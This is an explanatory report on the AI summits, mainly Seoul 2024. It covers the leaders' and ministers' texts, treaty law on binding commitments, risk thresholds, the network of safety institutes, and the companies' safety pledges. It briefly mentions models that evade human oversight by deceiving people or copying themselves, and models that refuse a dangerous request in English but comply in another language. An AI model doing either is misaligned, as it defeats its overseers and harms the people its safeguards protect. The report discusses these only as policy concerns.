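# Virtual leaders' sessions on AI safety and whether they produce binding commitments

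## Leaders' sessions, ministerial meetings and what makes a commitment binding

A summit is a meeting at which heads of state or government deal with one another directly instead of through ministers and ambassadors. Most summits end with a declaration, a few pages long, in which the governments give their views on a problem and promise to act on it. Governments have held summits on artificial intelligence since 2023, and some leaders now attend by video. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders adopted a declaration on AI safety in a video session, and ministers met in person the next day. Whether such a promise is binding depends partly on treaty law and partly on its wording, which officials usually settle before the leaders meet.

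Three kinds of meeting contribute to the process. In a leaders' session, heads of state or government take part themselves and one of them chairs it. A ministerial meeting brings together the ministers responsible for a subject, such as digital or finance ministers. At a technical meeting, officials, regulators or scientists draft texts, set standards or run tests.

### Who writes a summit text

Sherpas, the leaders' personal representatives, do most of the negotiating on a summit text beforehand. In the G20, a forum of nineteen countries, the European Union and the African Union, this work takes most of a year. According to the South African think tank SAIIA, working groups from the relevant ministries prepare each subject in a finance track and a sherpa track. Ministers meet during the year, adopt their own texts and settle points their officials could not. The sherpas then assemble one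 declaration. The 2026 calendar, as the Stimson Center (2026) listed it in May, put the foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October, the last sherpa meeting in Miami on 11 and 12 December, and the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

The drafting tends to run late. *G20 sherpas reach agreement on a Leaders' Declaration ahead of Johannesburg Summit* (Fabricius, 2025) reports that the sherpas negotiated for more than five days before the November 2025 summit, working through the final night, and agreed on a text at 8.30 on the Friday morning. The leaders adopted it at the start of their meeting on Saturday, as the Atlantic Council noted. Their discussions over the next two days therefore came too late to change the declaration.

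Peter Boehm, Canada's sherpa for six summits of the G7 (a group of seven large industrial democracies), described the 2018 summit at Charlevoix, Quebec, to Van Dusen in *Former G7 Sherpa Peter Boehm's Kananaskis De-Brief*. The sherpas first finished seven statements on single issues *ad referendum*, meaning subject to their leaders' approval. They left the general communiqué until last so that the chair could issue a statement instead if consensus failed, which it nearly did. After long meetings two weeks before the summit and two all-nighters during it, one phrase, "the rules-based international order", was still unresolved, and the sherpas took it to the leaders. Boehm attributes part of the trouble to an American team that lacked high-level sign-off on some themes. This is a weakness of the whole method, because a sherpa's agreement is only as reliable as the sherpa's access to the leader.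 The leaders agreed on wording, but within hours President Trump, by then on Air Force One, disowned the communiqué in a tweet.

Even so, leaders rarely fail openly to agree at the summit itself. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, knew of no year in which the leaders had prepared for a declaration and then failed to reach consensus at the summit. Hosts who expect trouble aim for less beforehand. Every summit from 2002 to 2006 produced a host's summary instead of a negotiated communiqué, and the Evian summit of June 2026 produced short separate statements with no overall text, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Trade, Conflict, and Critical Minerals Loom Large at G7 Summit* reported. An agreed declaration is therefore poor evidence that leaders agreed about anything difficult, because officials may have taken the difficult part out.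 Officials prepare ministers' texts in the same way. Deccan Herald's *G7 diplomats reach deal on joint statement for ministers to approve* reports that a final draft dropped the reference to a two-state solution that earlier drafts had stressed.

### What leaders add and what they lack

When officials write the text, leaders mainly contribute authority. A digital minister who wants to promise safety tests for AI models cannot overrule a trade ministry that opposes them or a finance ministry that refuses to fund them, but a head of government usually can. Leaders can also make concessions on one subject to gain something on another, such as giving way on tariffs in return for a security agreement, which no single minister has the authority to do. They can respond to events as well. According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, officials had prepared six of the seven joint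 texts from the G7's 2025 Kananaskis summit in advance, including one on AI, and negotiated the seventh at the summit in response to the war between Israel and Iran.

The G20 offers something close to a before-and-after comparison, because it began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors, and leaders began meeting only in 2008, during the financial crisis. The South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025) credits the leaders' forum with coordinated stimulus packages, the creation of the Financial Stability Board and, in the pandemic, a suspension of debt payments for poor countries. In the review's survey, nine in ten members called leaders' summits an effective format. This evidence is limited because governments were assessing their own work, and a crisis also pushes ministers to act. Members were satisfied with the G20's record on finance and tax but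 much less impressed by its work on culture, tourism and disaster risk. Leaders endorsed all of this work, so their presence can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that finance and tax had strong ministries behind them, and standing bodies such as the Financial Stability Board and the OECD that kept working between summits.

Leaders' most obvious constraint is time. They meet for a day or two, and in the G20 they receive the output of more than 20 working groups. Few of them know the subject in detail, and none of them does the drafting. Boehm describes the prime minister and sherpa sitting in the meetings, often for hours, while the rest of the staff stand back. Nobody in those meetings is going to work out which capabilities make an AI model dangerous or how to test for them. Leaders' authority is also limited at home, where a president who promises money may still need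 the legislature to approve it.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar division of labour for the AI summits. An annual summit would take decisions and make announcements, while technical and ministerial meetings in between would track earlier commitments and prepare the next ones. They also argue that a prominent host gives sherpas leverage because governments want something to announce. The paper is a policy memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, and its claim about leverage is plausible but not well demonstrated.

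### When a promise binds in law

A political commitment is a public promise by a government that creates no legal obligation. A legally binding commitment creates an obligation under international law, normally through a treaty in force for the state. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title.

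States usually become bound by a treaty in stages. Negotiators adopt a final text, and a representative of each state signs it. Some treaties take effect on signature alone, but most major ones also require ratification. Until it ratifies, a state that has signed must not defeat the treaty's purpose, but it need not carry the treaty out. To ratify, the government completes the steps its constitution requires, often including a vote in parliament, and then formally notifies the other parties that it consents to be bound. The treaty then enters into force on a date or after a number of ratifications that it specifies, but only for states that have ratified it.

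Article 7 of the convention sets out who may act for a state in making a treaty. An ordinary representative needs "full powers", a document authorising that person to sign, unless the states concerned have shown that they intend to do without one. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers need no such document because their office gives them the authority. The participants in a leaders' session could therefore bind their countries on the spot, but having that authority does not mean they have used it.

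They usually haven't. Article 7 is about capacity, and a text binds only if its authors intended it to. The case law is in Forteau's *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (2025), written for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that works on codifying international law. Three of Forteau's cases concern texts that leaders issued within a few months of each other in 1975:

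- In February the presidents of Bolivia and Chile signed the Charaña Declaration, which touched on Bolivia's lack of access to the sea. The International Court of Justice held in 2018 that it could have been a treaty if the two states had shown an intention to be bound. They had not.
- On 31 May the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey issued a communiqué in Brussels, recording their decision that the Court should resolve their dispute over the Aegean continental shelf. When Greece brought the case, the Court found no unconditional commitment in the communiqué to let it do so.
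- On 1 June, one day later, the heads of state of Cameroon and Nigeria signed the Maroua Declaration, which traced a maritime boundary. Nigeria later argued that it had never ratified the declaration. The Court held that it was a treaty, and a valid one.

Ministers have bound their states with no leader present. In a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain, the Court treated the minutes of a 1990 meeting, signed by foreign ministers, as a treaty because they listed commitments and did more than record a discussion. The Bahraini minister's later statements about his intentions made no difference. A memorandum between Kenya and Somalia was also binding, partly because it specified when it would enter into force and stated that the two ministers signing it had their governments' authority. The participants' rank is therefore fairly weak evidence of a text's status.

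Wording counts for more, and many foreign ministries keep lists of which words to use. Portugal told the United Nations that non-binding texts typically have "signatories" where treaties have "parties", and "will" and "decide" where treaties have "shall" and "agree". Clauses on ratification, entry into force, the settlement of disputes or registration with the United Nations also suggest a treaty. The usual summit declaration has none of these. It uses "we commit" or "we will", and governments release it to the press the same day without taking it to a parliament. They choose that form knowing what it means, which is why "we commit" in a declaration usually creates no legal duty. But the verb alone doesn't determine whether a text is binding. The minutes between Qatar and Bahrain were a treaty because they contained commitments, while the United Nations' treaty handbook contrasts legal obligations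 with "mere political commitments".

A text can resemble a treaty without being binding. The declaration on the South China Sea that China and the states of south-east Asia signed in 2002 has a preamble, calls its signatories "Parties" and uses the verb "undertake". An arbitral tribunal nonetheless found it non-binding, since most of it restated existing duties or expressed hopes for a later code of conduct. The tribunal also rejected China's argument that a run of bilateral statements had reinforced each other until they became binding. Similarly, if each declaration in a series of summits reaffirms the last, repetition alone won't make the promise binding.

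The Commission is still working on the boundary between binding and non-binding agreements. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented five draft conclusions in June 2026. Under these, whether a text is binding depends on the participants' intention, assessed case by case, and a clause saying that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to show that intention. The drafters included "normally" because other provisions might contradict the clause. They left the list of other indicators for a later session. Non-binding texts may also have indirect legal effects. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, reports that members of the Commission mentioned their use in interpreting existing treaties, their part in forming customary law and their role as a step towards a later treaty. The members have yet to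 work out how far these effects reach.

### Why governments choose one or the other

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, is the standard account of the choice between hard and soft law. It describes agreements along three dimensions, which are obligation (how far a text binds), precision (how exactly it specifies what to do) and delegation (how far states hand interpretation and enforcement to a third party such as a court). Hard law is strong on all three, and an agreement that is weaker on one or more is soft law.

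Supporters' best argument for hard law is that it makes commitments more credible. Breaking a treaty harms a government more than dropping a talking point, because the breach is easier to prove, may come before a tribunal and damages the government's reputation as a treaty partner. Ratification also writes the promise into domestic legislation and assigns agencies to carry it out, which makes it harder for the next government to abandon. By contrast, the political text agreed at the Charlevoix summit lost one of its seven backers before the closing day was over.

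One argument for soft law is that treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and a state that fears being trapped will stay out or insist on weak terms. Abbott and Snidal thought soft law especially useful under uncertainty, when governments don't yet know what burdens a rule will impose on them or whether it addresses the right problem. This is true of AI, where a definition of a dangerous model could be out of date before national parliaments had voted on it. Forteau found that the governments that commented on the Commission's project were anxious that it should not reduce the flexibility soft law gives them.

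Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway studied more than three thousand American texts for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023) and argued that, because nonbinding agreements escape the rules for treaties, neither Congress nor the public has had a systematic way to learn what the executive promised. The speed that makes political commitments attractive comes partly from avoiding that scrutiny.

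Much of the disagreement is about what governments would have done without the political commitment. If they could not have agreed on a treaty, even a loose commitment may be an improvement. If they could have agreed on one but chose a declaration because it was easier, they gave up a binding agreement. The texts seldom show which was the case. A good record of compliance with treaties does not resolve the disagreement either, since states may ratify mainly those that require what they were already going to do.

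### Four tests for a promise

Abbott and Snidal's dimensions apply to summit promises with small changes. Obligation becomes legal form, meaning whether the clause is legally binding and on whom. Precision covers who does what by when. Delegation becomes checking, meaning who verifies that the promise has been kept. Readers can assess all three from the documents on the day of adoption. The fourth test, delivery, has to wait because it depends on what governments do afterwards.

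To see how the tests work, suppose a leaders' declaration contains two clauses, one vague and one precise. The vague clause reads, "We commit to working together to promote the safe development of advanced AI." The precise clause reads, "By 31 March 2028 each participating government will give its AI safety institute the power to test advanced models before release, and the OECD will publish a yearly list of those that have done so." An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks.

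| Test | Vague clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment | Political commitment |
| Precision | No actor, action or date | Each government; a power to test; 31 March 2028 |
| Checking | Nobody | The OECD, every year, in public |
| Delivery | One workshop would count | Each government has granted the power or it hasn't |

People tend to misread the first row, because the precise clause sounds like law but isn't binding. To make it binding, the governments would have to put it in an instrument that they meant to be bound by, most simply a treaty that uses "shall" instead of "will" and has clauses on ratification and entry into force. If they did the same with the vague clause, they would have a binding duty to promote something loosely defined, which a government could satisfy with very little effort. Existing treaties contain many such duties.

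Delivery is the hardest test to apply fairly. A vague promise is almost impossible to break, so counting kept promises favours the governments that promised least. A precise promise may also describe something already under way. If half the governments had a testing law before parliament when their leaders met, the summit would have contributed less to a full list in 2028 than it seemed to. Judging delivery therefore requires finding out what each government had planned before the session as well as what it did afterwards.

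## Seoul 2024: leaders by video one day, ministers in person the next

The AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, hosted by South Korea and Britain, was the second in a series Britain had started at Bletchley Park six months earlier. It produced three government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union met by video on the first evening and adopted the Seoul Declaration and its annex, the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU met in person the following afternoon and adopted the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Because the two sessions had the same hosts and subject and took place on consecutive days, they allow a fairly direct comparison of leaders with ministers, though an imperfect one, since they also differed in format, size and membership.

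### The leaders' session on 21 May

*AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (Nam, 2024) reports that the hosts invited the leaders of the G7 countries, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of the United Nations, the EU and the OECD. They did not invite China, although Beijing had confirmed that an official would attend the ministers' session the next day. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Bletchley hosts had also limited China to the ministerial meeting.

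President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of the United Kingdom co-chaired the session. It ran from 8.30 to 10.12 in the evening, according to *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan). Nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD took part. So did eleven representatives of companies and other private bodies, according to *Global leaders vow to promote safe, inclusive AI at Seoul summit* (Daum News, 2024). If all 23 had spoken equally long, each would have had less than four and a half minutes.

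Prime Minister Kishida of Japan contributed only a video message. Australia took no part in the call but joined the outcome document, so the declaration opens with "world leaders representing Australia" and the others "gathered at the AI Seoul Summit". The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* lists Vice President Harris as representing the United States and Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, as representing the EU. It was still a leaders' session, since several heads of government took part and two leaders presided, but the two governments with the most influence over AI companies sent deputies.

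*AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government's official programme, lists one item that resembled checking, in which the hosts planned to ask "a limited number of participants" how they were fulfilling their Bletchley commitments. The published summaries suggest that leaders mostly described what their governments had already done. Kishida mentioned the AI safety institute that Japan had set up in February and the business guidelines it had released in April. Prime Minister Trudeau, according to his office, pointed to C$50 million for a Canadian institute, which was already in that year's budget. Yoon, however, described a plan for the future. He said that South Korea planned its own institute as "a node of the global network" (*Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Korean foreign ministry, 2024).

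This discussion could not have changed the declaration much. A day earlier, Wang Yun-jong, a deputy director of national security in Yoon's office, had told reporters that the leaders would adopt an agreement after their session and that it would probably name safety, innovation and inclusivity as the three essentials, which it did. In his closing remarks, Yoon said the session was important because a leaders' agreement raised the level of what ministers had agreed at Bletchley. The leaders also took note of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that 16 companies made the same day.

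### The ministers' session on 22 May

Lee Jong-ho, the Korean science minister, and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired the ministers' meeting at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in Seoul. The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'* gave its planned length as three hours and twenty minutes, about twice that of the leaders' session. The ministers divided the time between AI safety and what the programme called sustainability and resilience, which included AI's electricity use. On safety, they were to discuss the work of the national safety institutes and an interim scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, which an international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had just published.

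"Ministers" is not quite accurate here too, since Japan, for example, planned to send a parliamentary vice-minister. The programme provided for representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, as well as people from industry, universities and civil society.

Accounts conflict on whether China signed the ministerial statement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the discussion of safety, but it does not list China as a signatory. Landi (2024), in *Nations agree to develop shared risk thresholds for AI*, and MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) both reported at the time that China had stayed out. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* mistakenly reports that Chinese representatives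 signed. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, write that China "refrained from signing" the leaders' declaration, which implies a choice, but the hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session. China could have signed the ministerial statement, and the British government did not explain why China did not.

### The three texts compared

The declaration has nine paragraphs and about 700 words, the Statement of Intent has about 400 words, and the Ministerial Statement has 19 numbered paragraphs and about 1,700 words. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces all three in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

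None of these documents is legally binding. They contain no "shall", no ratification clause and no date of entry into force. The ministers come closest to law when they affirm "the continuing importance" of acting consistently with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention and other international law. Those treaties already bound the states that had ratified them, so the sentence adds no duty.

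The leaders' and ministers' texts differ mostly in their verbs. In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders recognise, welcome, support, advocate and look forward. They write "we will" only once, to promise that they will "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in conversations about governing AI, which a government could do by holding a seminar. On safety institutes, they "support existing and ongoing efforts" and "strive to promote cooperation", neither of which requires anyone to found or fund an institute.

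The annex, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), is more technical and more tentatively worded. In it, leaders "express our shared intent to take steps toward" a common scientific understanding. These steps "may include" exchanging evaluations (tests of what a model can do), sharing information about models and monitoring safety incidents. The only institutional promise in either leaders' text is "our shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", with no date, budget or list of members.

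The ministers were more definite, especially about promoting AI. They used "we are committed" or "committed to" four times, each time about promoting AI: access to AI resources for small firms and universities, resources for researchers, AI education, and advances in the technology. In the safety section, they instead "recognize", "acknowledge", "encourage" and "plan". Presumably they could all agree to promote AI and risked little by using a strong verb for it. Their firmest wording on safety comes near the end, where they "resolve to work together" on future scientific reports about AI risk. The final version of the Bengio panel's report did appear in January 2025, before the next summit, but by then the panel had a chair, a staff and a year's work behind it.

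| Test | Declaration (leaders) | Statement of Intent (leaders) | Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Political commitment | Political commitment, worded as intent | Political commitment |
| Precision | No deadline; one "we will", on including stakeholders | A network of institutes; no date or members | Proposals on severe-risk thresholds before the next summit |
| Checking | None | An intention to "report progress", to nobody in particular | None, apart from the next summit itself |
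| Delivery | Mostly too vague to judge | Institutes launched the network in November 2024 | No agreed thresholds by late 2026 |

### One promise in full: thresholds for severe risk

A risk threshold here is a level of danger, or of a dangerous capability, at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Suppose a government worries that a chatbot might help an amateur make a nerve agent. A threshold would replace the untestable standard "too dangerous" with something a laboratory can measure, such as a score on a set of chemistry tasks or how much further novices get with the model's help, and would attach a consequence to reaching that level.

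The two texts that the leaders adopted don't contain the words "threshold" or "severe". The leaders come closest in the declaration, where they recognise the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models. In this context they "note the Frontier AI Safety Commitments", in which the companies promised to set thresholds for themselves. "Note" is about the weakest verb in diplomacy, since it records that something exists without approving it. The leaders thus left the companies to decide how much danger is too much and gave no view of their own.

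The ministers acknowledged that governments, alongside companies, academics and civil society, had a role in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They said such risks could come from a system that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or from one with the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. In the closing section of their statement, they planned to identify the thresholds and define the dangerous capabilities, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025.

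The ministers' wording is much more precise than anything from the previous evening. It names a subject, gives two examples and sets something like a deadline. But the deadline is only an "ambition", and it applies only to "proposals". "We" refers to 27 countries and the EU together, and the ministers assigned no government or institute to write a first draft. They also did not say who would receive the proposals in Paris or what would happen if none arrived.

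Public accounts overstated the ministers' promise. The British government announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Landi reported that they would develop "an internationally recognised threshold". The ministers' text does not describe the thresholds as "shared" or "internationally recognised", so a government could have brought a paper on its own national thresholds to Paris and claimed to have done its part.

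Governments' next step was mostly consultation. In its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2024), open until 1 October 2024, the OECD asked the public what kinds of threshold would be useful and what should happen to systems that exceed them. Over the same months, 166 experts rated 98 statements about thresholds in the *Survey on Thresholds for Advanced AI Systems*. They generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together and that different types should serve different purposes. They disagreed on how to set thresholds, how many there should be, and what role to give those based on the amount of computing power used in training.

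That disagreement remained as the Paris summit approached, although ministers had hoped eight months earlier to have proposals for thresholds ready by then. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a January 2025 report in which the Future Society, a non-profit, and its partners were still asking the summit's participants and the safety institutes for a roadmap to concrete thresholds. In *AI risk thresholds*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, urged governments to use the summit to take "first steps", including agreeing that international thresholds were needed at all.

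The OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) was a two-hour side event in Paris on the morning of 7 February. The OECD and the British safety institute organised it and cited the Seoul ministers' ambition as part of the background. The programme included no ministers, and the speakers came from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office, the British institute, research organisations and the OECD's nuclear agency.

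The discussion, which the organisers summarised in the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, showed why setting thresholds was hard. American aviation rules put the acceptable probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work with such a number because they know what an aircraft is for and have decades of accident data. A frontier model has many uses, changes every few months and has little history of accidents. Some participants objected that nuclear power had also been new when people started discussing thresholds for it. Others pointed out that any threshold involves a judgment about how safe is safe enough, which tests alone cannot settle. The summary ends with open questions, including what to do when a system crosses a threshold.

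According to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025), the summit's statement covered public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Neither the United States nor Britain, which had promoted the thresholds promise in Seoul, signed the statement.

Governments still lag behind companies in setting risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative set of the kind the ministers had in mind, and that most existing thresholds came from companies' own safety frameworks. These thresholds differ even in what they measure. Several companies use a model's capabilities, whereas Meta starts from harmful outcomes, such as the automated break-in of a well-defended corporate network, and works backwards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*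 (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus even on the best methods for modelling such risks, which governments would need before they could defend a particular number.

On any ordinary reading, the ministers did not deliver. Governments gave the expert panel in Paris no proposals to consider, though a lenient reader could argue that the panel itself counted as "consideration". The scientific difficulty partly excuses them, but the EU had already written a threshold into its AI Act, which treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as potentially posing systemic risk. Legislators agreed on that figure even though training effort is only a rough measure of danger. The European Parliament passed the act in March 2024, two months before the Seoul summit, and it entered into force that August.

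### The network of AI safety institutes

The leaders followed through better on their one institutional promise. On 21 November 2024, officials from ten institutes and government offices launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The founding members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes the network as "affirming and building on" the Seoul Statement of Intent and names four areas of work: research, testing, shared approaches to interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

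Joint testing has been the most concrete part of the members' work. They ran a first exercise in November 2024 and a second in February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second, in which institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. This is a sensible subject for an international body because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language, and no single institute has native speakers of every language.

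A third exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. The members published the results when they met in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). American representatives attended that meeting, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025), but the network did not list the United States as a participant in either of the 2025 exercises. That matters because most of the leading AI companies are American.

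In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All ten members stayed, and Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as reflecting the network's "evolving priorities". The new name omits the word "safety", which the British institute had already dropped when it became the AI Security Institute.

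The members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guidance document, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance is for outside organisations that test models, and it covers choosing a benchmark, making results from different testers comparable, drawing out a model's full abilities and keeping records. The advice on comparability is useful because two laboratories can get different scores from the same model just by giving it different amounts of time or different instructions. The members planned to turn to agents next.

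The network fully meets the Statement of Intent, in which the leaders expressed an ambition to develop one. It exists, meets regularly and publishes work. But that standard was low, and the network's mission statement doesn't let it demand access to a model or delay a release. Members share results only "as appropriate".

It's also doubtful that the leaders caused much of this. Britain, the United States and Japan already had institutes, and Canada had budgeted for one. Canada and Britain had announced closer cooperation between their institutes on 20 May, the day before the leaders met. On the day of the video session, the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a plan to bring the institutes together in San Francisco later that year (Ramage, 2024, *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*). Such a plan takes weeks to prepare, so her department cannot have been waiting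 for the leaders' decision. Kenya became a founding member of the network although it had no part in the leaders' texts. The leaders probably gave officials an occasion to announce the network and a document to cite when asking for money or staff. CSIS considered the growth of the institutes and their agreement to cooperate the most substantive results of the summit, which seems fair as long as the leaders don't get credit for the institutes themselves.

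### South Korea's own institute and law

The summit had its best chance of changing domestic policy in South Korea. The government intended to open its institute by the end of 2024, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, and it opened that November. Yoon had announced the plan in front of other leaders and tied it to the network, so a host without an institute would have been embarrassed in San Francisco. This is reasonable evidence that the summit had influence, but it is weaker because Japan and Canada had decided to create institutes without hosting a summit.

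South Korea's AI law owes less to the summit. The National Assembly had already failed to pass a draft AI Basic Law before the leaders met, so the idea cannot have come from the summit. The Assembly took it up again and passed an act in December 2024, which took effect in January 2026. The act creates legal obligations for companies, which the Seoul texts do not. A Korean legislator could have supported the bill by quoting the Ministerial Statement, in which governments "recognize our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier AI. But none of the three Seoul texts required legislation, and domestic politics explains both the earlier failure and the later success at least as well.

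### After the chairs left office

Within a year of the video session, six of the nine people who had represented countries in it were out of office. Sunak called a general election and lost it in July 2024, about six weeks after the session. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025 for declaring martial law the previous December. Kishida, Harris, Trudeau and Chancellor Scholz of Germany had also left office by early May 2025.

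The institutes continued through changes of government. Ritchie and colleagues report that Britain's new Labour government kept its safety institute and brought back Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for Bletchley, to write its plan for AI. In opposition, Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025. South Korea stayed in the network under Yoon's successor, Lee Jae Myung. GDN Online's *South Korea unveils its AI ambition in US* reports that Lee's own AI summit, in San Francisco, concentrated on investment and partnerships with technology companies. The United States also remained a member through a change of president.

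The network did not depend on the leaders who had endorsed it, because it had staff, budgets and a calendar of meetings, and a new government would have had to decide to leave. But no one was responsible for fulfilling the promise on thresholds. Once the British ministers who had championed it lost the election, no official had to explain in Paris why the proposals were missing.

### Why the ministers' text was more specific

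The leaders avoided anything that might lead to a limit on companies. They did adopt the Statement of Intent, which covers data sets, testing methods and research security, so they were evidently willing to endorse technical detail when officials had prepared it. This makes the difference between the two days hard to explain by rank alone, with leaders setting broad aims and leaving technical matters to people who understand them.

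Wang could describe the declaration the day before the leaders met, so they would have received the same text if they had met in person. The session, with 23 participants in 102 minutes, left no time to argue about wording, and Kishida's message, if he recorded it beforehand, could not respond to anyone. But leaders who travelled to Johannesburg for the G20 in 2025 also adopted a declaration that their sherpas had finished in advance. The ministers in Seoul, who did meet in person, can't have written much of their own statement in the room either, since they had one afternoon to clear 1,700 words with 27 governments. Video had more effect on attendance and news coverage. The Asia Business Daily expected a smaller event because it was virtual, and CSIS found that both were lower than at Bletchley. The video format also probably made the leaders' session possible, since few heads of government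 would have flown to Korea for an evening only six months after the last summit.

The 28 participants in the ministers' session adopted a more specific text than the eleven in the leaders' session, even though a smaller group should find it easier to agree on specifics and most of the eleven already worked together in the G7. Membership seems to have affected the wording on political values. The leaders called for AI to "protect and promote democratic values, the rule of law and human rights". The ministers, who included those of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, mentioned human rights but not democracy.

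The remaining explanation is a planned division of labour, and there is direct evidence for it. In their preamble, the ministers refer to the three priorities "discussed on day 1" and say that they "now seek to focus on actionable items to implement them". The programme likewise gave the leaders a general theme and the ministers working sessions. The hosts designed the leaders' declaration to be general. This explains more of the difference than rank, video or size does, though a single summit cannot rule out those factors because they all changed at once.

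The promises were divided oddly between the two sessions, however. The leaders promised a network of safety institutes, which the institutes could have formed on their own authority and were already forming. Science and technology ministers made the promise on thresholds for severe risk, even though such thresholds involve national security, industrial policy and possibly a ban on selling a product, and only a head of government can settle conflicts between ministries over these matters.

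Seoul is the only one of the four summits where the leaders' session was held entirely by video, so the series has no second case against which to test these explanations. Leaders attended in person in Paris in 2025 and in New Delhi in 2026. Bletchley was mixed, with Yoon joining its leaders' session online.

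## Safety pledges companies made before heads of government

The 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promised more than the leaders who "noted" those commitments in Seoul. The companies accepted a deadline, described what they would publish and agreed to stop if a model became too dangerous.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, lists nine American signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai joined the pledges even though the hosts had left the Chinese government out of that day's leaders' session.

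### What the companies promised in Seoul

Each company pledged to publish a "safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. In its framework, a company sets its own rules for which dangerous abilities it will test for, the thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and the safeguards it will add to stay below them. The companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen their thresholds.

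Suppose tests show that a new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and the company's framework treats that risk as intolerable. The company first tries safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering users' requests and protecting the model against theft. It then estimates the remaining risk. If that is still too high, under the fourth of the eight numbered paragraphs the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

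Few governments have promised anything as concrete about AI. However, each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and estimates the remaining risk, and it need only consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs also "may evolve in the future", provided they explain the changes in public. Read literally, this would let a company whose model crosses a threshold raise the threshold, publish its reasons and go ahead.

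### Who met the Paris deadline

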